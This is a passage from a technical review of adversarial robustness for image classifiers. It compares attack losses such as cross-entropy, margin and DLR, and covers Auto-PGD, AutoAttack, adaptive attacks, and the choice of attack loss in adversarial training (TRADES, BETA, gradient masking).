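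Croce and Hein found that in a CIFAR-10 network released by Atzmon and colleagues, the cross-entropy gradient is zero at almost every pixel value, so PGD barely works. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy under PGD changes markedly when the logits of a TRADES network are multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Rounding is one possible reason, but the scale also changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes. If the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the second class gets 73% of the weight among the wrong classes and the third gets 27%. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the second class more than 99.9%, so cross-entropy acts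 almost exactly like the margin loss. Multiplying them by 0.01 gives each wrong class about half. The scale therefore affects which classes PGD pushes toward, even though it does not affect which images the model gets wrong.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends on the logits only in ways that can matter to the model's decision. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin loss by another difference of logits:

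$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y) = \frac{\mathrm{M}(z,y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{M}$ is the margin loss, $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ is the third highest. For the logits (2, 1, 0), with the first class true, the loss is −1/2. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −100/200, which is still −1/2. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the constant cancels in both differences. Since the loss at every image stays the same, so does its gradient with respect to the pixels.

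The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss lies between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and is positive when it is wrong, so its sign shows whether the model has made an error, as the sign of the margin loss does. The margin loss is fairly robust to rescaling of the logits, because PGD discards the size of the gradient and only an extreme scaling factor could make the gradient vanish.

The third-highest logit is there for a reason. If the denominator used the second-highest, a correctly classified image would have the same lead above and below the line, and the loss would be stuck at −1. A targeted version, which aims at one wrong class $t$, runs into this problem when $t$ happens to rank third. Croce and Hein therefore use the average of the third and fourth logits in its denominator:

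$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

Because the DLR loss is a ratio, an attacker can also raise it by making the denominator larger. If the logits go from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, −2), the loss rises from −0.50 to −0.25, but the true class is still ahead by 1, so the image is no closer to being misclassified.

Xu and colleagues remove the scale in a different way. A network's last layer computes each logit from a list of features and a list of weights for that class. They replace the logit with the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which can't exceed 1, and apply cross-entropy to the cosines. With two classes, the probability of the true class never exceeds 0.88, so it can't round to 1. They later multiply the cosines by a constant, which raises this limit. But the model's decision also depends on the length of each weight list and on a constant for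 each class, which the cosines leave out. The model can therefore classify an image correctly even when a wrong class has the highest cosine.

### Auto-PGD

A fixed step size is the other weakness that Croce and Hein set out to remove. The best value varies between models, and with a fixed step the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, even if the attacker runs many more. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box, and reduces it when progress slows, leaving the user to set only the number of steps.

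```
step = 2 * eps
for each attack step:
    goal = project(x + step * sign(gradient of the loss at x))
    new  = project(x + 0.75 * (goal - x) + 0.25 * (x - previous))
    if loss(new) is the highest so far: best = new
    if this is a checkpoint and progress is poor:
        step = step / 2
        new  = best
    previous = x
    x = new
```

The second line inside the loop adds momentum. The image moves three quarters of the way to where PGD would have put it, plus a quarter of its previous move. The first step has no previous move, so it goes the whole way. Without momentum, a step of 2ε would move the image from corner to corner of the box. Suppose the first step raises a pixel ε above its original value, and then its gradient changes sign. Ordinary PGD would move the pixel to ε below its original value. Auto-PGD moves it by 0.75 × (−2ε) + 0.25 × ε = −1.25ε, which leaves it 0.25ε below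 its original value, inside the box.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch allows the attack to explore the box before it settles. At each checkpoint it halves the step size in either of two cases:

- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the highest loss found has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

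After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best image found so far, because smaller steps are only useful near a good point. An attack at 8/255 that halved its step every time would reduce it from 16 colour levels to a sixteenth of one.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It lost mostly on models where the best fixed step was 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking in these models, since PGD with such large steps behaves more like a random search. The table gives mean robust accuracy over the 43 models, with the version of ordinary PGD that most often did best.

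| Attack loss | Ordinary PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the mean by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while the better search lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. DLR's advantage over the margin loss is in the worst cases. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. The choice among the three losses made little difference on models trained for a Euclidean budget.

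### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs two versions of Auto-PGD and two older attacks. The first version maximises cross-entropy in a single run. The second maximises the targeted DLR loss, with one run against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, much as MultiTargeted and BETA do. Both use 100 steps per run.

The third part, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, rather than maximising a loss inside the box. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as locally flat, and succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits the budget. It uses the gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. The fourth part, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's output scores, so it works even where gradients are useless. It makes up to 5,000 queries.

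Each part of the attack fails to break at least one model that another part breaks. The table shows robust accuracy on two networks from Mądry's group and one each from Atzmon and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues. The network from Xiao and colleagues has misleading gradients.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
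| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models that give a fixed answer to each image. On 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

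### Which loss won on which models

Targeted DLR was the best single attack, alone or tied, on 35 of the 49 models, including nearly all of those trained on photographs. Square Attack was best or tied on all nine MNIST models. Cross-entropy was not the best attack on any model. At worst, it left a model with 89.48% accuracy when targeted DLR reduced it to zero. Targeted DLR was always within 12 percentage points of the best attack.

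That comparison is unfair to cross-entropy, which had one run against nine. Croce and Hein also report an untargeted version of the DLR attack, with five restarts, for 45 of the models. A single cross-entropy run left lower accuracy than those five restarts on 15 of the 45, including the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group (44.75% against 46.03%) and all five CIFAR-10 models with a Euclidean budget. So a good part of targeted DLR's lead comes from searching class by class, as it did for MultiTargeted. But cross-entropy won by less than 2 points on each of these 15 models, and on its worst model it again trailed by 89 points. Evaluating with cross-entropy alone therefore usually makes little difference to the measured accuracy, but occasionally gives a completely wrong result.

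The ranking reverses for models with built-in randomness. Their answer to the same image can change from one run to the next, so an image just across the decision boundary may be classified correctly the next time. Maximising cross-entropy drives the probability of the true class as low as possible, which makes the error more likely to persist. On nine such models, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was stronger than Auto-PGD on DLR every time, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. On three of them, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to smooth out the randomness. The other six results are not fully independent, because they come from three versions of one defence. Croce and Hein attacked these versions without averaging and used the same adversarial examples for all three at each of two budgets.

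### Switching losses within one run

AutoAttack gives each loss its own run. Switching losses partway through a single run takes less computation. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) runs PGD on cross-entropy for 50 steps, then on the margin loss or DLR for another 50, continuing from where the first 50 ended. The paper tests this on 25 adversarially trained models, with a step size of ε/4 and no random start.

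With a single loss for all 100 steps, the margin loss was stronger on 22 of the models. Cross-entropy was stronger on two, by 0.35 and 1.16 points, and they tied on one. The margin loss won by as much as 6.3 points. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss beat both on all 25. Compared with the better of its two losses, the switch lowered robust accuracy by these averages:

| Dataset | Models | Cross-entropy, then margin | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
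|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 1.05 points | 1.39 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.81 points | 1.19 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 2.08 points | 2.29 points |

The second combination looks better mainly because DLR alone was a little weaker than the margin loss here. The two combinations gave final accuracies within 0.1 points of each other on every model. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained nothing, presumably because the two losses are very similar.

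The likely reason is that the losses get stuck in different ways. The margin loss can keep pushing toward a wrong class that never overtakes the true one within the budget, as in Gowal and colleagues' one-pixel example. Cross-entropy pushes toward all the wrong classes at once, so it can move the image to a point where a more promising class becomes the strongest wrong class. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes. Their printed numbers must contain an error, because the nearest misclassified point is 0.50 from the image, beyond the stated budget of 0.4. With a budget of 0.6, PGD succeeds with cross-entropy and gets stuck with the margin loss, as they describe.

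The exact way the loss changes during the attack seems to matter little. Antoniou and colleagues compared a three-stage version of their attack with two earlier ones, GAMA-PGD and the MD attack, on the CIFAR-10 models. GAMA-PGD adds a term for the squared distance between the clean and perturbed logits to the margin and gradually removes that term. The MD attack begins with only one of the margin's two logits. With the same step sizes and 100 steps each, the three-stage attack came within half a point of the other attack in all but one of 30 comparisons.

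AutoAttack is still useful. On five of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein also tested, it left accuracy 0.3 to 1.0 points lower than the three-stage attack did. But it used 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on each image where all its component attacks failed.

### Reducing the cost

The targeted DLR runs are among the most expensive parts of AutoAttack, and two Hungarian researchers have tried to get the same result from an untargeted attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compute Auto-PGD's first gradient with cross-entropy and use the DLR loss after that. An extended version adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth. These are results for three of their networks, with one run of 100 steps for each untargeted attack:

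| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% (272 s) | 48.12% (1,106 s) | 37.43% (648 s) |
| DLR | 68.23% (276 s) | 43.92% (1,103 s) | 32.52% (647 s) |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% (276 s) | 43.14% (1,103 s) | 31.44% (648 s) |
| Extended version | 67.44% (275 s) | 42.88% (1,107 s) | 31.40% (648 s) |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% (1,938 s) | 42.70% (6,343 s) | 31.28% (3,294 s) |

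The extended version came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on these networks and took between a fifth and a seventh of the time. The targeted attack was stronger on all twelve models tested, by 0.01 to 0.70 points. The time saving was smaller on the four models where the untargeted attack had five restarts, and there the targeted attack took only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. The order of the losses matters, since starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy left 69.55% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network, making it a weaker attack than DLR alone.

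Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point aren't meaningful in these results. For the same CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 67.31% under the cross-entropy and targeted attacks combined, slightly higher than under the targeted attack alone. Adding an attack can't raise accuracy, so the two figures must come from different runs.

Ordinary PGD also wastes much of its time revisiting the same images. Its next step depends only on the current image, the loss and a fixed step size, so if it returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever. In the two-pixel example, PGD reached a corner of the box at the fourth step, and a fifth would have left it there. On real networks, the attack often alternates between two points on the edge of the box.

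Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, store a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stop the attack when one recurs. They also stop as soon as the model makes an error, which typically takes two or three steps when the attack succeeds. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, they got exactly the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD on all 12 models they tested. Their method took about 90% fewer steps on four of the five ImageNet models and 42% fewer on the fifth. On the CIFAR models, the reduction ranged from 1.7% to 96.4%. On two of these, PGD hardly ever repeated a perturbation, and the checks made the attack marginally slower.

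When PGD enters a loop, it is stuck, but the image may not be robust. When Doldo and colleagues jumped to a new random point after each loop, accuracy fell by at most a further 0.34 points on the seven CIFAR models. Changing the loss can lower accuracy far more. For a CIFAR-100 network with 75.22% clean accuracy, their PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 48.19%, or 47.85% with the jumps. Targeted DLR reduced it to 42.70% on the CIFAR-100 network in the table above, which has the same architecture and clean accuracy and is very probably the same network. The steps saved by stopping early would be better used on a different loss than on more restarts.

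Doldo and colleagues also claim that plain PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD, but their evidence is doubtful. On four of the seven CIFAR models, their Auto-PGD left accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than plain PGD did, which suggests they ran it incorrectly. For one of the four, a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35% accuracy, while Croce and Hein got 61.74% with one run of Auto-PGD on the same loss. Doldo and colleagues tested Auto-PGD only with cross-entropy because they saw little difference between cross-entropy and DLR, but on the CIFAR-100 network above the difference was more than 4 points.

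### Attacks through intermediate layers

All the losses so far are functions of the model's final logits, but an attacker with full access to the model can also use its earlier layers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks trained against PGD resist changes at the input but remain highly vulnerable to perturbations at their intermediate layers. An attack built on this finding performed about as well as PGD.

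Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, developed the idea into a stronger attack. They freeze the model and train a small extra classifier on the output of an intermediate layer, which gives that layer its own logits. PGD then maximises a loss on a weighted average of the extra classifier's logits and the model's. When the extra classifier is already wrong, the attack uses only the model's logits. In most models the second-to-last block of layers was the weakest, though in one it was the sixth from the end. On several defences that held up well against PGD, attacking an intermediate layer alone caused far more errors than attacking the output.

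Their loss is another way to fix the scaling problem. It divides the logits by the true class's lead and then applies cross-entropy, so (2000, 1000, 0) becomes (2, 1, 0). The attack has to treat the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, with two classes, the gradient would be zero, because the lead after division is always 1.

Yu and colleagues report stronger results than AutoAttack's published results from November 2020. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediate layer, because LAFEAT also uses momentum, shrinking steps, a separate search for each wrong class and several different weightings of the two sets of logits. LAFEAT requires extra training for each model tested, which AutoAttack was designed to avoid.

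### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Because AutoAttack's settings are public and the same for every model, a trainer can try many variants of a defence and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score, which partly selects for models on which its four attacks happen to fail. A defence may also have a weakness that none of the four was built to exploit, or that they would find only with more computation.

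In Croce and Hein's own results, AutoAttack left the model by Xiao and colleagues with 18.50% accuracy. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, instead of 5,000 queries and one restart, accuracy on a sample of 500 images was 8.0%. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the ultimate attack.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that the attacker should adapt the attack to the defence. They attacked thirteen defences published at leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Almost all the original papers had already tried an adaptive attack, but often reused one that had broken an earlier defence. The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones they replaced. Because no single strategy would have worked on all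 thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Their method starts with the loss, which should be easy to optimise and consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can end at an image that the model classifies correctly. Cross-entropy, which they call the typical starting point, is inconsistent when there are three or more classes, as the four-class example in the previous section showed. The 0-1 error is consistent but gives the attacker no gradient. The margin loss has the right sign, but an attack that maximises it can get stuck. The two requirements conflict, which helps explain why the evidence keeps favouring combinations of losses.

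Inconsistent losses were part of the problem in five of the thirteen defences. Some defences, for example, add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack must then fool both the classifier and the detector, so a loss that measures only misclassification no longer tracks the attack's success. One remedy is to pick an ordinary image of another class and perturb the original until the network's internal features match that image's. The perturbed image should then pass a detector that relies on those features. In other cases the loss was adequate but the search worked poorly, and a method without gradients did better.

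The strength of a tailored attack depends on its designer's skill and patience, and defences tested against different attacks are hard to rank. Antoniou and colleagues describe a common compromise of running AutoAttack first and then trying adaptive attacks aimed at the model's weaknesses.

The attack also needs to be reliable when it supplies training examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples, so the model never learned to resist stronger ones.

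## Which loss the attack inside training should use

In training, unlike in testing, the model's weights adapt to the attack that generates the examples. Even if a loss helps the attack find more errors on a fixed model, training with that attack may therefore produce a model with errors that the attack no longer finds.

### Plain adversarial training and TRADES

Plain adversarial training uses cross-entropy as both the attack loss and the training loss. The best-known alternative is TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) derives it by splitting the robust error into two parts. The first part comes from images that the model gets wrong without an attack, and the second from images that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. Lowering one part can raise the other. For example, if the correct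 label alternates along a line in stretches of width ε, a classifier that follows every change makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can always reach the next stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(x,\,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

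Here $p(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities for the image $x$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two lists of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, is zero if the lists are identical and positive otherwise. If a perturbation changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), the probabilities go from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), and the divergence is 0.42. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value, and papers differ on which prediction they put first.

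The constant β sets how heavily the loss penalises a changed prediction. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%.

In TRADES, the attack maximises only the KL term, while the training loss also includes the clean cross-entropy. The clean cross-entropy does not depend on δ, so the perturbation that maximises the KL term also maximises the whole training loss, and the argument from Danskin's theorem covers TRADES too. However, the attack never uses the true label. It moves the prediction away from the one for the clean image, and if that one was wrong, the perturbation may correct it.

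The divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so PGD cannot start there. Zhang and colleagues first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. They also write the second term as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, where later papers use a KL divergence. If the clean prediction is the target, the two versions differ only by the entropy of that prediction, which depends on the weights but not on δ. The attack is then the same, but the weight updates differ.

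### Six combinations on CIFAR-10

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) combined each of these two training losses with three attack losses. One reason to try the margin loss was that it had made attacks converge faster in earlier work, which matters when the attack has only ten steps.

Their network had 36 million weights. One set of runs used only CIFAR-10. In the other, half of each minibatch came from 500,000 extra images, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled by a separate classifier. They kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images. The weaker of their two tests was PGD-40 on the margin loss. The stronger one ran Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and on the DLR loss, with five restarts of 100 steps each, followed by MultiTargeted with ten restarts of 200 steps.

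| Training loss | Attack loss in training | Clean | Clean, extra data | Weaker test | Weaker test, extra data | Stronger test | Stronger test, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 90.93% | 53.87% | 61.46% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Plain | KL | 88.21% | 91.86% | 50.67% | 59.49% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Plain | Margin | 85.12% | 90.01% | 54.72% | 61.53% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
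| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 89.12% | 54.19% | 61.25% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 88.36% | 53.85% | 61.11% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 86.88% | 54.47% | 61.37% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

Plain training with a margin attack has the highest accuracy in both columns for the weaker test, so that test alone would favour the margin loss. Under the stronger test, its accuracy is 5.9 points lower without extra data and 6.4 points lower with it. With a cross-entropy attack, both falls are 3.1 points. TRADES shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with falls of 3.2 and 3.6 points for the margin loss and between 1.4 and 2.3 points for the other two losses.

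Gowal and colleagues conclude that using a margin attack in training causes noticeable gradient masking. The evidence for training with cross-entropy instead is good, because the margin loss gave lower robust accuracy in all four comparisons under the stronger test, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. It is less certain that gradient masking is the cause, because every part of the stronger test uses gradients, and the usual check for masking is an attack that doesn't. The table also has no results for ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, which would show whether the margin-trained models resist only the attack they trained on.

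The table also doesn't support a general rule that the two losses should match. Without extra data, the most robust model came from a mismatched pair, TRADES with a cross-entropy attack, which beat TRADES with a KL attack by 0.85 points. With extra data, the KL attack was better by 0.47 points. Ten runs of plain training varied by about ±0.25 points, and most other rows report the better of only two runs, so the second difference could easily be chance. Mismatched pairs that did not involve the margin loss showed no unusual fall between the two tests. Plain training with a KL attack fell by 2.1 and 2.6 points, less than plain training with a cross-entropy attack. It was also less robust but more accurate on clean images, possibly because a KL attack can turn a misclassified image into an easier one.

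### How a margin attack could hide errors

A perfect search for the highest margin would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The problem must therefore come from the imperfect search, which takes ten steps, each toward whichever wrong class has the highest score at that step. Gowal and colleagues do not give a mechanism, so what follows is conjecture.

Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel in an image of a deer by $t$ times ε, where $t$ ranges from −1 to 1. The cat logit minus the deer logit is $-1.0+0.8t$, and the dog logit minus the deer logit is $-1.2-1.5t$.

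| Pixel | Cat minus deer | Dog minus deer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest allowed | −1.8 | 0.3 | dog |
| Clean image | −1.0 | −1.2 | deer |
| Lightest allowed | −0.2 | −2.7 | deer |

On the clean image, the cat is the strongest wrong class, so a margin attack lightens the pixel and ends at an image the model still classifies correctly. Cross-entropy gives the cat 55% of the weight and the dog 45%. Lightening the pixel would change the weighted total at a rate of 0.55 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1.5, or −0.24, so the cross-entropy attack darkens it and finds the error. With random starts and small steps, the margin attack misses the error 54% of the time and the cross-entropy attack misses it 41% of the time.

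When the margin attack misses, the trainer lowers the loss at the lightest pixel, and the error at the darkest pixel may remain. If training changes the cat's difference to $-0.6+0.4t$, the cat's score still never exceeds the deer's and the dog error is as large as before, but the cat scores above the dog over more of the box. The margin attack then misses the error 66% of the time, and the cross-entropy attack misses it 31% of the time. The model would look more robust to the attack used in training than to a different one.

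Training a real network involves thousands of pixels and many weight updates, some of which would remove the error rather than hide it. The example shows only that attacking the leading wrong class can allow this kind of failure. A separate search for the dog class would darken the pixel and find the error from any starting point.

### Masking when the losses match

Matching the losses does not rule out masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks with the ordinary KL attack and found large differences between runs that differed only in random seed. A normal run had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while an unstable run had 28.7% and 10.4%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the unstable network's accuracy to 12.2% by itself, while Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced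 it only to 19.2%. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient attack is much more direct evidence of masking than a gap between two gradient attacks.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1 and seven were unstable at β = 3. None were unstable at β = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues had used for their most robust CIFAR-10 model.

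Li and colleagues suggest that the instability arises because the attack's loss does not use the label. The attack pushes the clean and perturbed predictions apart, while the weight update pulls them together, which it can do by making the loss surface too rugged for PGD to climb. In the unstable run they followed, accuracy on perturbed training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones. The weight gradient of the KL term spiked when the trouble began, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

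### Robust overfitting and training with BETA

Robey and colleagues view the margin loss more favourably. Part of their case concerns robust overfitting, in which a model becomes less robust on test images while its robust loss on the training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it when they repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry's group. The error under PGD-10 fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, but had risen to 51.4% by the end of training. For TRADES, the error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6%, and for an ImageNet model at a budget of 4/255 it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and affects training with multi-step attacks.

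The standard remedy is early stopping, keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues argued that with early stopping, plain training matches TRADES, whose published error was 43.4%. But Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early, tested them with a much stronger attack than PGD-10, and found TRADES more robust by 1.1 points without extra data and 1.0 points with it.

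Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attack loss. In their view, training against perturbations that maximise cross-entropy does not target the worst-case error, so a later fall in robustness is to be expected. Their alternative runs BETA on each training image and trains the network to lower the cross-entropy at the perturbation BETA returns. The table compares the best and last checkpoints of small CIFAR-10 networks. The number after BETA is the steps per class, and the other two methods used ten steps in total.

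| Training | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA-5 | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-10 | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-20 | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The BETA-10 network lost only 0.2 points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, while the PGD network lost 6.5 under PGD-40. But the BETA-20 network lost 1.0 point under the BETA attack and BETA-5 lost 1.4 under PGD-40, so "eliminates" slightly overstates the effect on robust overfitting. It is also unclear how much the PGD network overfitted, because it lost only 1.7 points under Auto-PGD. Its last checkpoint had higher accuracy under Auto-PGD than under PGD-40, even though Auto-PGD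 is normally the stronger attack, so one of these tests may be faulty.

With early stopping, BETA-10 was no more robust than PGD. Their accuracy under Auto-PGD differed by 0.04 points, or four test images, but BETA-10 was 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. BETA-20 was 0.9 points more robust than PGD and 1.6 points less accurate on clean images. No measure of variation between runs is given for any of these figures.

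BETA changes both the loss and the amount of searching, so these experiments do not show that the loss is responsible for the reduced overfitting. The perturbations from nine searches may simply be harder for a network to memorise than those from one. Robey and colleagues compared BETA with PGD of up to 20 steps, whereas BETA-10 computes 90 attack gradients for each image. A fairer control would use a cross-entropy attack with the same 90 gradients, ideally divided among the nine wrong classes.

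### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies seem to disagree about whether a margin attack belongs in training, but they tested different attacks on different networks.

| | Gowal and colleagues | Robey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | ResNet-18, which is smaller |
| Margin attack in training | One search toward the leading wrong class | Nine searches, one per wrong class |
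| Attack steps | 10 | 5, 10 or 20 per class |
| Forward and backward passes per image | 11 | 46, 91 or 181 |
| Checkpoints reported | Best | Best and last |
| Strongest test | Auto-PGD on two losses, then MultiTargeted | Auto-PGD or BETA |

The difference in the searches may be enough to explain the conflicting results. If a margin attack fails because it targets a class that can never become the model's prediction, BETA avoids the problem by targeting every class. It needs about eight times as many passes as PGD-10 training at the same number of steps.

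BETA-trained networks may also have some masking that the tests missed. The best BETA-20 checkpoint's accuracy was 3.9 points lower under Auto-PGD than under PGD-40, compared with drops of 1.6 points for PGD training and 4.4 for TRADES. The drop was only 0.9 points for BETA-10, so there is no consistent sign of a problem. But Robey and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack only on other groups' models. They did not test BETA-trained networks with Square Attack or a long targeted search, so their figures for those networks are less reliable than the stronger column in Gowal and colleagues' table.

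Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed version that trains on all nine perturbations, giving more weight to those with a higher margin. They give no results for this version, which would use the eight searches that BETA discards.

For someone who stops training early and has limited compute, both studies support using a single cross-entropy or KL search. It is about as effective as BETA and takes less compute, while a single margin search is a poor substitute.

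### The attack loss in recent recipes

Gowal and colleagues used TRADES with its usual KL attack for their final models, both with and without extra data, although the cross-entropy attack had done better in their comparison without extra data. They added weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a network with 267 million weights. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with it, compared with previous records of 53.74% and 59.53%.

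Much of that gain came from choices unrelated to the attack loss. Without extra data, weight averaging alone added 1.4 points to plain adversarial training, slightly more than switching to TRADES did. Plain training with a larger perturbation budget of 9.6/255 reached 51.81% when tested at 8/255, almost the same as TRADES.

Later work has concentrated on data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) builds on a recipe that trains on images generated by diffusion models, and tests it with up to 50 million of them. It improves the results further by using the diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises related work on CIFAR-10, in which robust accuracy rises with the size of the network and the synthetic dataset but levels off near 90%, partly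 because some of the perturbed images fool people too. Both papers attribute improvement to data and scale rather than to a new attack loss. No controlled comparison like the six-way table of 2020 seems to exist for recipes of this size.

Mixed attack losses still appear. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems design machine-learning methods, includes a training method, written by GPT-5.4, whose attack maximises cross-entropy plus a margin term. The method also gives more training weight to images with a low true-class probability or a small margin, and replaces the label with a blend of the label and the clean prediction. Because it makes these changes together, one could not tell from its robust accuracy whether the margin term in the attack helps.

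## Defences with altered training losses, and what a fair comparison requires

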